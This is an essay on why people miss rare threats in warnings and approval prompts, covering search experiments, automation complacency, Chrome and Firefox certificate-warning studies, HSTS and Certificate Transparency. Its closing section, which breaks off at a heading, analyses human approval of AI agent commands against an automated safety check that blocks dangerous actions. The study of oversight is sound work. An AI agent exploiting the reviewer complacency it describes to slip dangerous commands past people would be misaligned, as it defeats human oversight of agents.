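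People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer, so they may never look at the target. This may depend on the task, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early stopping as the explanation for misses in moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches at target rates of 10% and 50%, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

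These causes call for different remedies. An undo button helps someone who realises a second later that they approved the wrong case, if the decision has not yet taken effect, but it doesn't help someone who never looked at the relevant line. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's study took less than three seconds per picture, so the result applies best to reviewers who approve cases at a similar pace. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explained misses in radiology, where reading a scan takes 30 to 90 seconds and one laboratory study had found no significant prevalence effect.

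According to the formula, changing the stakes should also move the threshold. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewards reduce the prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports the same for motivation and for misleading feedback. But a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Wolfe's group tried seven changes in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, and they raised false alarms as well. *Errors in visual search* (2024) reports that people seem to miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that more time and attention may be the only cure.

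### Reduced checking of reliable automation

In the search experiments, people's only task was to search. Someone who oversees an automated system usually has other work and can leave the system running on its own.

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants had to detect failures of an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability either stayed constant or varied over time. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at detecting failures, which the researchers called automation-induced "complacency". When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Participants could evidently recognise the failures, but they looked less carefully when other tasks competed for their attention.

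Repeated failures keep people alert, so a test with only one failure is more realistic. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) reports two studies of the same design. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them. More demanding displays also impaired monitoring. People who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, although this correlation alone can't show that trust caused the lapses.

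The decline is worrying because experience usually improves performance. Reviewers may do their best work in their first week, so a test at the end of training could overstate how well they will perform a year later.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable, although the word "complacency" suggests a fault of character. A pilot with several tasks has to divide attention between them, and it is natural to give less to the part that never seems to fail. Herley's argument about security advice also applies here, because whether someone checks too little depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss would do. The experiments show that people check reliable systems less, which does not by itself prove that they check them too little.

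The same problem recurs with AI aids that flag suspicious cases. Caruso and colleagues list AI cues among the influences on the prevalence effect, but do not estimate how large that influence is. Researchers whose grant is summarised by Grantome observe that AI tools for clinicians have helped less in practice than theory predicts, and propose to test whether the rarity of disease is part of the reason.

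The threshold formula shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are failures, and an aid flags 90 of them along with 5% of the harmless cases. That leaves ten failures among 9,415 unflagged cases, or about one in 940. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who aims only for accuracy would catch about 10% of failures without the aid, but fewer than 1% of those the aid missed. This assumes the missed failures are no harder for a person to spot than the others, which is probably optimistic. To catch 84% of the failures the aid missed, the reviewer would have to treat a miss as about 940 times as bad as a false alarm, and would flag nearly 1,500 harmless cases to find eight of the ten.

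## What changing a warning's design achieves

A new warning page can raise the catch rate by improving users' sensitivity or by lowering their threshold for turning back. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, who designed Chrome's current style of warning, call these two goals comprehension and adherence in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted users to understand the threat well enough to make an informed decision or, failing that, wanted the page to steer confused users to safety.

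### Pictures, extra clicks and house style

Google's first large experiment tested how much of the gap between Chrome's clickthrough rate of 70% and Firefox's 33% was due to the warning page itself. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome, which kept the browser and its users the same. For ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned some of its users to one of seven warning pages. These users saw 130,754 warnings in total.

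| Warning page | Clickthrough rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's own | 67.9% |
| Chrome's, with a policeman | 68.9% |
| Chrome's, with a criminal | 66.5% |
| Chrome's, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's, without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's, in Google's house style | 55.8% |

Showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning lowered the clickthrough rate by about 12 percentage points. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, where about 15% of people turned back. Adding that box to Chrome might have lowered the rate by another 8 points. Design therefore explains between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers, or about a third to a half.

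Adding pictures to the warning barely changed how many people clicked through it. The researchers tried them because psychologists had found that people behave more cooperatively near an image of watching eyes. The picture of a criminal lowered the clickthrough rate by 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically significant in so large a sample but of little practical use. Google's house style made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to make the page look ordinary and easier to dismiss.

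The copy also required a second click to continue, a step the earlier Firefox data did not cover. Of the people who made the first click, 98% made the second, so a simple extra click evidently deters hardly anyone who has already decided to continue. But the 98% excludes people who never made the first click, and some of them may have left because they saw no obvious way to proceed.

That left the text, the layout and the choice of default button as likely causes of the 12 points.

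### Plainer text and a more prominent way out

The problem given on Chrome's old warning page was a certificate from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". Felt and colleagues replaced this with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. This lowered the text's reading level, measured by a standard readability formula, from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade.

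They tested whether people understood it better with short online surveys, which collected 7,537 answers. Each respondent saw a mock warning with the old text, the new text or another browser's text, and answered a question about it:

- **Who is the threat?** Respondents chose whether ignoring the error while checking email might let in malware or let a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% for the old text. Guessing would have scored 50%.
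- **What is at risk?** When the warning was for a bank's site, only 18% correctly chose bank statements, with either text. More than 60% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.
- **How likely is an attack?** People rated the danger higher for paying bills than for watching films, which is sensible because banks seldom misconfigure their sites. But they did so whichever text they saw.

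The researchers had followed the usual advice on writing warnings and found that parts of it conflict, because a short text without technical terms can't explain much. In *Improving SSL warnings*, a slide presentation of the same work, Felt gave the new text an A for brevity and plain language, and a D for whether it contained enough information.

The layout was a different matter. Chrome's old page gave the two choices equal prominence. The new one put the safe choice on a bright blue button and reduced the other to a grey text link, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design". In June and July 2014 they tested it on people using pre-release versions of Chrome:

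| Text | Layout | Adherence rate | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text added 1.2 points by itself, which could easily be due to chance. The new layout added another 26. The researchers were surprised that yellow did worse than grey, because yellow is a conventional warning colour. They did not test the new layout with the old text, so some of the layout's effect may have depended on the simpler wording.

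Google released the grey version in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% (of 24.7 million warnings) in the last month of the old page to 62% (of 20.2 million) after the release. It was still 61% around the end of the year, so novelty is unlikely to explain the rise. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, but its results agree closely with those of the experiment.

The 62% counted as turning back includes anyone who overlooked the "Advanced" link or opened the same address in another browser, so some of them may still have reached the site. Felt and colleagues could not measure how often this happened. They found no complaints in Chrome's help centre from people unable to find the link, but people who switched browsers would have had little reason to complain there.

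Mozilla used the same approach when it rebuilt Firefox's warnings. The new page has a blue button labelled "Go Back (Recommended)" and, behind "Advanced", a grey one labelled "Accept the Risk and Continue". Mozilla also dropped the word "connection" from the heading because people in its user study thought it meant their internet connection was faulty.

In a survey, 22% to 50% fewer people said they would try to ignore Firefox's new warning page, and 29% to 60% fewer said they would try another browser. These figures are weak evidence of behaviour, since people in earlier studies said they would be more careful than they were. Mozilla's live test found no significant drop in Firefox use, but the company published no clickthrough rate from it.

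One of Mozilla's changes gave users better information. If the device's clock is wrong, the new page shows the date it is set to and explains how to correct it. The user can then fix the clock and let the browser repeat its checks, without having to guess whether an attacker is responsible.

### Making people look at the decisive line

Certificate warnings rarely contain a line that shows whether it is safe to proceed, but other security messages do. For example, the publisher's name in a Windows installation prompt may show that something is wrong. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested ways to draw people's attention to that name.

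They paid people to review three online games. The third game's site, which the researchers secretly ran, appeared to need a Microsoft program called Silverlight, and 2,277 people reached the installation message. For some, the publisher was "Microsoft Corporation". For others it was "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters. Because the experiment included harmless cases as well as suspicious ones, it can separate sensitivity from threshold, which the Chrome experiments can't. These are the results for four of the twelve versions of the message:

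| Version of the message | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61% | 63% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
| Moving highlight, then a short delay | 31% | 60% |
| User must retype the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

With the standard message, people installed the suspicious program almost as often as the genuine one. The highlight and delay halved installations of the suspicious program and hardly affected installations of the genuine one. If each refusal counts as a stop, sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told the two programs apart, rose from about 0.07 to 0.73, which is still low.

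Retyping the name did not guarantee that people took it in. Of the 96 people who saw the suspicious name in that version, 37 failed to pick it out of a list afterwards. Some people noticed the name and installed the program anyway. Of the 31 who installed it, 23 could identify the false publisher. In pilot tests, people who installed the program despite noticing the name often said their antivirus software would protect them.

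A second experiment had a different result. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to read every file on the computer. With the standard message, 57% of people granted the harmless request and 51% the dangerous one. When a highlight and a ten-second delay came first, those figures fell to 24% and 19%. The delay made people more reluctant to grant either request, but sensitivity hardly changed: d′ was about 0.17 without the delay and 0.16 with it. Only 71 people saw the delayed version, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. A misspelt company name is also an easier clue than a permission, because users have to weigh a permission against what a game might reasonably need.

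Both experiments showed each person one message. To test the effect of repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people dismiss the same box repeatedly for two and a half minutes. A line in the box that had shown the number dismissed then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, only 14% of people with a plain box followed it. The figure was 15% with the yellow-on-black highlight, which had worked well when people saw the message only once. It was 58% among people who had to drag the mouse across the line before they could continue, and 73% among those who had to retype it. Dragging took a median of 37 seconds the first time and under five seconds with practice.

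Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), then varied the number of repetitions. They found that the two methods that forced people to handle the text, dragging and retyping, appeared resistant to habituation. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran part of the experiment with the original software. The table shows the share of people who followed the instruction at once:

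| Boxes dismissed beforehand | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Dragging, 2014 | Dragging, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Dragging worked better than the plain box every time, but in the replication its effect faded too. The drop from 55% to 37% is larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.015), so the safer assumption is that forced interaction slows habituation rather than preventing it. In both experiments, people clicked through boxes for money over a few minutes, with no security at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence about a message that someone sees once a month.

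Busse and colleagues also ran a version in which participants earned a bonus of up to 50 cents by accepting messages signed by the University of Bonn, and lost all of it if they accepted one signed "Unknown". The bonus cut the share of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. Here too, the line people needed to read was on the screen, and the bonus gave them a reason to read it.

### Warnings that change their appearance

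A designer can also reduce habituation by varying how a warning looks each time it appears. An early version, from 2007, shuffled the positions of the buttons. Anderson and colleagues tested warnings that varied in appearance, measuring attention with brain scans and mouse movements, and found that people habituated to them substantially less than to fixed ones. Of the twelve variations the group developed, the four that held attention best were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

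In the three-week experiment with Android apps, Vance and colleagues had 102 students download and rank apps from a shop that appeared to belong to someone else. One group saw a fixed warning, and the other saw warnings whose design changed. The students had to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and they passed a quiz on the list before starting. At first, both groups rejected 87% of the apps that broke the rule. After three weeks, the group with the fixed warning rejected 55%, and the group with changing warnings rejected 76%.

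Conditions favoured the students, who knew exactly what to look for and could see the forbidden permission written on the screen. About 37% of the warnings they saw were for risky apps, so real failures were thousands of times more common than among certificate warnings. The published analysis also covers only the risky apps, so we don't know how often students rejected safe ones. We therefore can't tell whether the changing warnings kept students better at telling risky apps from safe ones or just made them more likely to refuse.

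A certificate warning that changed its appearance would probably also hold people's attention for longer, but it would usually still contain no suspicious detail like "Miicr0s0ft" for them to notice.

### Why Chrome's redesign moved the threshold

After Chrome's redesign, people turned back far more often, but the surveys found little or no improvement in their understanding of the threat. The new page also gave them no more evidence about whether a particular warning was real. This suggests that users' threshold for turning back fell while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

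The field data can't confirm this, because Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings marked real attacks. The new page may have helped some people who would have recognised an attack if they had stopped to think, but nothing in the results suggests that it did.

*Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2011) reports an earlier experiment with 733 people that compared four existing security warnings with two redesigned versions of each, in low-risk and high-risk situations. Some redesigns improved people's understanding and made them more motivated to take the safest action. The experiment did not show that people responded differently when the risk was high. Motivation also seemed to predict safe behaviour better than understanding did, which fits the failure of Chrome's new text and the success of its blue button.

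Suppose that users turn back equally often from real and false warnings, and that one warning in 15,401 is real, as in the earlier example. If adherence rises from 37% to 62%, users turn back 250,000 more times per million warnings. This raises the catch rate by 25 percentage points, a large gain for users under attack. But only about 16 of the additional decisions to turn back stop an attack, and the rest turn users away from safe sites.

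### When a lower threshold is worth having

Whether this is a good trade depends on what a wrong stop costs. The earlier calculation for certificate warnings, in which turning back took a minute and paid off only if an attack would cost more than about $3,700, works for any alarm. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss from a missed attack and C the cost of stopping something harmless. If reviewers can't tell the two apart, more stops are worthwhile when

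L / C > (1 − q) / q

Malware warnings are nearly always true, so the right-hand side is close to zero and almost any nudge towards safety is worthwhile. For the certificate warnings in the example, the right-hand side is 15,400.

On the web, wrongly turning someone away from a safe site often does little harm. Someone looking up a recipe can use another site, and someone who is sure that a warning is a false alarm can still click "Advanced". Turning users away can even help if it pushes developers to obtain valid certificates, as Felt and colleagues hoped. However, the users who turn back are inconvenienced and may not benefit themselves.

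The trade-off is much worse when users have no other site to go to. An employee who can't open the payroll system, or a citizen who can't file a tax return due by midnight, loses much more than a minute.

Outside the browser, stopping a case often means refusing someone something they are entitled to. In a hypothetical benefits office, software flags claims for a clerk to check, and one in 100 flagged claims is fraudulent. To catch more fraud, a manager makes the "Reject" button bright and hides "Approve" behind a menu. If the clerk can't tell which claims are fraudulent, each extra fraud stopped comes with 99 wrongly refused claims, and some of those claimants will miss their rent. The office's figures would still show a higher catch rate. If the software flagged a claim because of a particular discrepancy, such as two different dates of birth, putting that discrepancy where the clerk has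 to read it could help the clerk catch more fraud without refusing everyone else.

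## Fewer warnings, remembered choices and blocks that cannot be bypassed

Improving the design of a warning page does not reduce the number of false alarms users see. Chrome's developers therefore also tried to show warnings less often, partly by having the browser do work it had left to users.

### Removing the causes

Acer and colleagues made four changes to Chrome based on the causes of false alarms they had found, and expected the changes to replace about 25% of its certificate warnings. They wanted the browser to solve the problem without the user noticing or, where it couldn't, to show a page that named the fault and explained how to fix it. They also had to make sure the changes didn't help attackers, who can make an attack look like a harmless fault.

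The clearest success was in handling missing intermediate certificates on Android. From version 58, Chrome on Android could download these certificates itself, and the share of Android's certificate errors caused by their absence fell from 36% to 3.0% by August 2017. The browser still checks that the completed chain leads to a trusted root, so the change does not help an attacker with a self-signed certificate.

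When a device's clock was wrong, Chrome began showing a page about the clock instead of the general warning. Users can't click past this page, so they have to correct the time. Chrome first detected wrong clocks by comparing the device's time with the date Google built that copy of the browser, which identified 68% of them. It later got the time from a Google server, which raised the figure to 96%. The server signs its response so that an attacker can't forge it.

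In 53% of the reports involving the clock page, the user changed the clock by at least six hours before leaving, compared with 3.9% when Chrome showed the general warning for a wrong clock. But the two groups weren't alike. Chrome showed the clock page only to people whose clocks were wrong enough for the cruder method to detect, and those people had no other way to reach the site in Chrome.

The login pages of hotel and airport networks were harder to identify. Chrome looks for them by requesting a page whose contents it already knows and checking whether something else comes back. The researchers read 100 reports in which this test had found a login page, and in 34 of them the test was wrong. It also missed 30.1% of the login pages that the researchers' own rules identified, probably because Chrome waits three seconds for an answer and only 54% of answers arrive by then. The researchers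 calculated that giving Chrome a list of certificates used by known login pages would nearly double the detection rate.

The fourth change was for sites whose certificate covers example.com but not www.example.com, or the reverse. Chrome now tries the other address and sends the user there if it works. This happened in only 1.8% of wrong-name errors. The researchers started with this pair of addresses because the same owner almost always controls both, which isn't true of every pair of related names.

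If the four changes had eliminated a quarter of all false warnings, one warning in 11,551 would be real in the earlier example, instead of one in 15,401. That would spare people many interruptions but give them hardly any more reason to believe the remaining warnings. The actual reduction was smaller, because some of the replaced warnings became clock or login pages that still stopped the user.

### Remembering the user's answer

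Someone who visits the same badly configured site every day doesn't need a new warning each time. In early 2016, Weinberger and Felt found four policies among eight browsers for how long to remember a user's decision to continue. Safari on iPhones remembered it permanently, while Microsoft's Edge forgot it when the browser closed. Chrome's engineers had originally chosen to forget it on closing too, because that was easy to program.

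Remembering a user's choice for a short time produces more false alarms, while remembering it for longer gives an attacker more time to exploit a single wrong answer. Weinberger and Felt compared these two problems by randomly assigning Chrome users to six policies. They let the experiment run for three months so that even the longest-lasting decisions could expire, and then counted 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days.

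Weinberger and Felt measured adherence and what they called the regret rate. They counted it as regret when someone continued past a warning, then turned back on seeing the same warning again after Chrome no longer stored the decision.

| How long Chrome remembered | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
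| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

They decided to accept a rise of up to five percentage points in the regret rate, and one week gave the highest adherence within that limit. Google adopted the one-week policy in Chrome 45 in September 2015. Across 9.3 million later warnings, adherence was 71.8% and regret was 18.2%.

Weinberger and Felt point out that the storage policy changed adherence by up to 19 points, almost as much as the 25 points from Chrome's visual redesign. But much of this gain may come from showing fewer repeat warnings. Of every 100 warnings under the original policy, people turned back at about 56 and clicked through 44. If remembering choices for a week did nothing except remove 19 of the 44 warnings that people clicked through, they would turn back at 56 of the remaining 81, or 69%. Adherence would then have risen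 by almost as much as it actually did, without anyone becoming more careful. Weinberger and Felt hoped that people would come to trust the remaining warnings more over time, but we can't tell from the adherence rate how much of the gain came from greater trust and how much from the missing repeats.

The regret rate is also hard to interpret. As the researchers acknowledge, a person may turn back because of a distraction, and after three months people may have less need of the site. Nearly all the warnings were false, so most of the decisions people "regretted" had done them no harm.

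The risk of remembering a user's choice for longer depends on what the browser stores. Chrome stores a fingerprint of the certificate along with the site's name, so if a user accepts a club's self-signed certificate and an attacker later presents a different one, Chrome shows a new warning. A browser that stored only the name would accept the attacker's certificate without a warning. Similarly, someone who tells an AI agent to stop asking about a kind of action may be permitting more than they had in mind.

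A user who accepts an attacker's certificate is worse off under the new policy, since the attacker can then intercept that site's traffic for a week without another warning. Before the change, Chrome would have warned the user again after a restart, and its average session lasted slightly less than a day. Chrome limits the damage by cancelling the exception as soon as it receives a valid certificate for the site. This would protect someone caught in a brief attack like the MyEtherWallet theft once they returned to the real site, but not someone whose government or internet provider intercepts every visit. Under either policy, the attacker can capture a password typed on the first visit.

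When Weinberger and Felt surveyed people in Australia and the United States about which policy Chrome followed, about half or more in each country said they didn't know. In a separate survey, just over half wanted Chrome to remember their choice only while they were using the site, which is closer to the policy Google had dropped.

### Blocks that nobody can click through

Browsers can also refuse to let the user continue. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012) defines a standard way for a website to require browsers to use secure connections. If such a site's certificate fails, the browser shows an error page with no way to proceed. An earlier draft, *Strict Transport Security*, says the aim was to make these errors fatal "without direct user recourse", because people were clicking through them.

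A browser normally learns of a site's HSTS policy on an earlier visit, so a first-time visitor has no protection. Browser makers protect first-time visitors to some sites by building a list of those sites into the browser, a practice called preloading. During the 2013 interception of GitHub, Chrome and Firefox blocked only people who had visited the site before, which is what happens when a site uses HSTS but isn't on the list.

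Preloading also caused some of the blocks that made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings in Akhawe and Felt's data. The other blocks came from pinning, in which Chrome accepted only particular certificates for some sites.

HSTS lets the site's owner decide, and the owner knows much more than a visitor about whether the certificate should be valid. Owners who ask for the block probably also maintain their certificates better than average. If harmless errors affected only one connection in 100,000 at such a site, and attacks affected one in a million, blocking every connection with an error would turn away ten safe visitors for each attack stopped, compared with 15,400 at the average false alarm rate.

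However, a site owner can't prevent errors that start on the visitor's device. Felt and colleagues report in their slides that wrong clocks caused 20% of HSTS errors. These visitors weren't under attack, but they couldn't reach the site until they fixed their clocks, and before Chrome added a page about wrong clocks, the error didn't make the cause obvious.

Website owners make mistakes too. During the United States government shutdown that began in December 2018, more than 80 certificates on government websites expired, according to Silicon UK's *US Government Shutdown Disrupts Security On .Gov Sites*. One belonged to a Justice Department site that used HSTS preloading, so most browsers refused to open it at all. A week later, the number of expired certificates had reached 130, according to iTnews' *US .gov sites dropping like flies as certs expire*.

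Most of the affected sites didn't use HSTS, so their visitors could click through the warning. Paul Mutton of Netcraft, the internet services company that counted the certificates, thought this was dangerous too. In OODA Loop's *TLS Certificates for Many .gov Domains Not Renewed Due to Government Shutdown* (2019), he says people intent on a task are more likely to ignore such warnings, which leaves their traffic open to interception.

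The block kept visitors out of a Justice Department site that was very probably safe. Visitors to the other sites could still get in, but had to judge for themselves whether an expired certificate was hiding an attack. Blocking seems worse for a page of public documents, but may be better for a page where people enter tax details. Somebody also has to be able to respond quickly when a block is wrong, and the shutdown had interrupted the work of the people who normally renewed the certificates.

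### Adding a check with few extra warnings

The KLAYswap attackers had a certificate from a trusted authority, so neither better error pages nor HSTS would have stopped them. Certificate Transparency is a system for discovering certificates that an authority should not have issued. The authority submits each certificate to logs that anyone can inspect and that can only grow. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and the browser rejects certificates that arrive without enough of these promises.

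*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, describes a 2011 attack on internet users in Iran. A trusted authority had wrongly issued a certificate for Google's sites, and it passed every check. A public log lets a site's owner search for certificates it never requested. If the KLAYswap attackers' certificate was in the logs, Kakao could have found it there, though KLAYswap's customers would still have seen no warning. Logs shift the task of noticing the failure from customers, who see no sign of it, to the owner, who can compare the log with a list of its own certificates. The owner still has to look in time, which is difficult if the attack lasts only hours.

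Chrome could not demand this of every site at once. In early 2018, 63.2% of the secure connections that Chrome assessed met its rules, so an immediate requirement would have broken more than a third of them. Google had therefore been introducing the requirement in stages:

- **Early 2015:** Chrome applied it to "extended validation" certificates, which involve extra checks on the owner. The penalty for failing was mild, since Chrome stopped showing the owner's name in the address bar but still opened the site.
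- **From 2016:** It applied to new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had wrongly issued some in the past.
- **September 2017:** Other sites could ask Chrome to enforce the rule for them.
- **Late July 2018:** Chrome enforced it for all certificates issued after 30 April that year, and older ones kept working.

In February 2018, failures of this check made up 0.02% of Chrome's full-page certificate errors. By early September, when the requirement covered 42.6% of connections, the share had risen to 3.4%. Stark and colleagues attribute the smooth introduction partly to the small number of certificate authorities. Once an authority had changed its system, its customers' new certificates complied without any action by the site owners.

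In one week of September 2018, people clicked through 49.0% of the new Certificate Transparency warnings, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings they could bypass. The warning pages looked almost the same, so the wording is unlikely to explain the difference. Eight of the ten sites that caused the most Certificate Transparency errors belonged to governments, and people may have continued because they had no alternative.

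Stark and colleagues also read 75 discussions of the error on Chrome's help forum. In 60% of them, someone had suggested or tried a wrong explanation or fix, such as turning off antivirus software. In 19%, users noted that the site worked in another browser. People who post on a help forum aren't typical users, and many of these had encountered a bug in Chrome. But the discussions show how a false alarm can lead someone to remove a real protection.

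The overall rate of 28.2% is far below the 70.2% that Akhawe and Felt measured in 2013. The visual redesign and the week-long memory both came between the two measurements. As with the storage experiment, the drop overstates how much more careful people became, because the later figure excludes many repeat visits.

According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, from 15 March 2027 the browser will show a full-page warning for certificates that depend on an authority using an older type of cryptographic key, ECDSA P-256. Google has contacted every authority with affected keys, but owners of affected sites will need to replace their certificates before that date to spare visitors the warning.

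### Limiting how often people see a warning

A site that offers no secure connection does not trigger a certificate warning, because it has no certificate to check. For years Chrome opened such sites and labelled them "Not Secure" in the address bar. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without a secure connection.

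The label had appeared only after the browser had connected, by which time an attacker might already have altered the page. Users also never saw it if an insecure address immediately redirected them to a secure one, even though an attacker could take over the connection during the redirect.

Asking users before every insecure visit would have been impractical in 2015, when only 30% to 45% of Chrome page visits were secure. By around 2020 the share had reached 95% to 99%, but then it stopped rising. Even at that level, a warning on every insecure visit would have interrupted most users regularly, so Google looked for warnings it could leave out.

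The largest source of insecure visits was private addresses, such as those of home routers and company intranets. Their owners can't easily get a trusted certificate, because many different networks use the same address. The risk is also lower, since an attacker has to be on the same local network. Leaving these addresses out raised the secure share of visits on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%, and on Windows from 95% to 98%. Google also asked the companies responsible for the most insecure visits to change their sites.

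Chrome also remembers a user's permission to open an insecure site until 15 days after their last visit, according to *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, a guide from Chromium, the project that develops Chrome's underlying code. Someone who uses an insecure site regularly may therefore see the warning only once. Users can turn the feature off, and employers can exempt particular sites. The new warning doesn't change how Chrome treats certificate errors.

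Google tested the setting on a small percentage of users before committing to a launch date. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. By measuring how often each person would see the warning, Google could check before launch whether it would take up too much of people's limited attention.

The change shipped on schedule, and DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* on 21 October that it was on by default for everyone. It had been released earlier to users who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. Google's early figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), show that nearly 95% of desktop users see no insecure-connection warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Warning rates are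 lower on phones.

In a browser with billions of users, 1% is still millions of people, and they are the most likely to get used to the warning. The early figures also count only how often the warning appears, so they can't show how many people continue past it or whether it has stopped any attacks.

A rare warning can still be uninformative. Chrome correctly reports that the connection is insecure, but an attacker is probably tampering with very few of these visits, so the user has little evidence about whether this visit is dangerous. The remembered permission is also weaker than the one for certificate errors. An insecure site has no certificate for Chrome to fingerprint, so the permission covers any server that answers at that address. If an attacker takes over the connection a month later, a regular visitor who has kept renewing the permission will see no new warning.

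## People approving and checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents stop before a risky step and show an approval prompt, where the user must allow or block that one action. Someone who sees a certificate warning faces a similar choice, but a browser shows the warning only after a check has failed. An agent that requests approval for every command shows the same kind of prompt before a harmless command as before a disastrous one.

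An approval prompt that appears before every action has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, so its predictive value equals the base rate. Its appearance, unlike that of a certificate warning, doesn't change the odds of a problem, and the user has only the prompt's text to judge by.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in place of approval prompts. In this mode, a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous. By November, new interactive sessions started in auto mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

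Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that informed this change. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

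Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The researchers had planted the failure, so they could measure a catch rate directly, which nobody can do with browser data.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, and so would a growing expectation that every prompt is safe. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so some of those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

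The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have taken more risks, as the role-players in the Harvard bank study did. A tester who thought the environment was disposable might even have understood the command and approved it anyway. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made testers more careful than they would be at home.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, so it had an interest in the result. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but independent researchers should replicate a result this important.

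### What people added to the automated check

If the automated check misses 11% of dangerous commands, it seems sensible to keep the human reviewer as well. Anthropic's counts show how much that would have helped. The check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people refused six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow from the totals:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
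|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and software stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The software alone stopped 89.0%, so people caught six more commands, or 0.6 percentage points.

People refused 5% of the 116 commands that the software check missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused 13.6% of the missed commands, or about 16, and so added more to the check. Some dangerous commands probably look more innocent than others to both people and software.

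If all 1,053 tests were independent, chance would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. But the tests may not have been independent. If many testers saw the same few commands, one command that nearly everyone misjudged could account for much of the shortfall.

The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if they knew software was checking too. They might check even less, as people do with other reliable automation. But these testers had to answer every prompt, and a person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better than 13.6%, though the experiment did not test this. Auto mode goes back to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

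### Blocked safe commands and remaining misses

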